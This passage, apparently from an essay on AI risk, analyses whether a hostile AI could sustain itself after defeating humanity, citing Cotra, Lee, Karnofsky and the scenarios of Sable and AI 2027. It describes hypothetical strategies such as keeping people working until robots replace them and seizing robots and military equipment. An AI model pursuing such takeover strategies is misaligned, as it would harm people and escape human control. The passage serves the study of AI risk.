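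The reply also assumes that the AI could keep itself running after defeating people. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks a population of AIs that could survive and grow without humans is plausible within five to ten years. Cotra and Lee disagree about this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, and Lee believes it might never happen. Until AIs reach that point, an AI that wrecked the human economy would lose the people who make its chips and maintain its power supply. Its money would also be worthless, because nobody would be left to accept it.

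An AI could get round this problem by keeping people at work until robots could replace them, as Sable does. But it would have to wait for the robots, as the AIs in *AI 2027* do for more than two years.

The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario are human-level, so they can't rely on superhuman inventions to take over sooner. They might start with a cheap headquarters, but they would still have to build or gain control of enough robots and military equipment to defeat everyone else.
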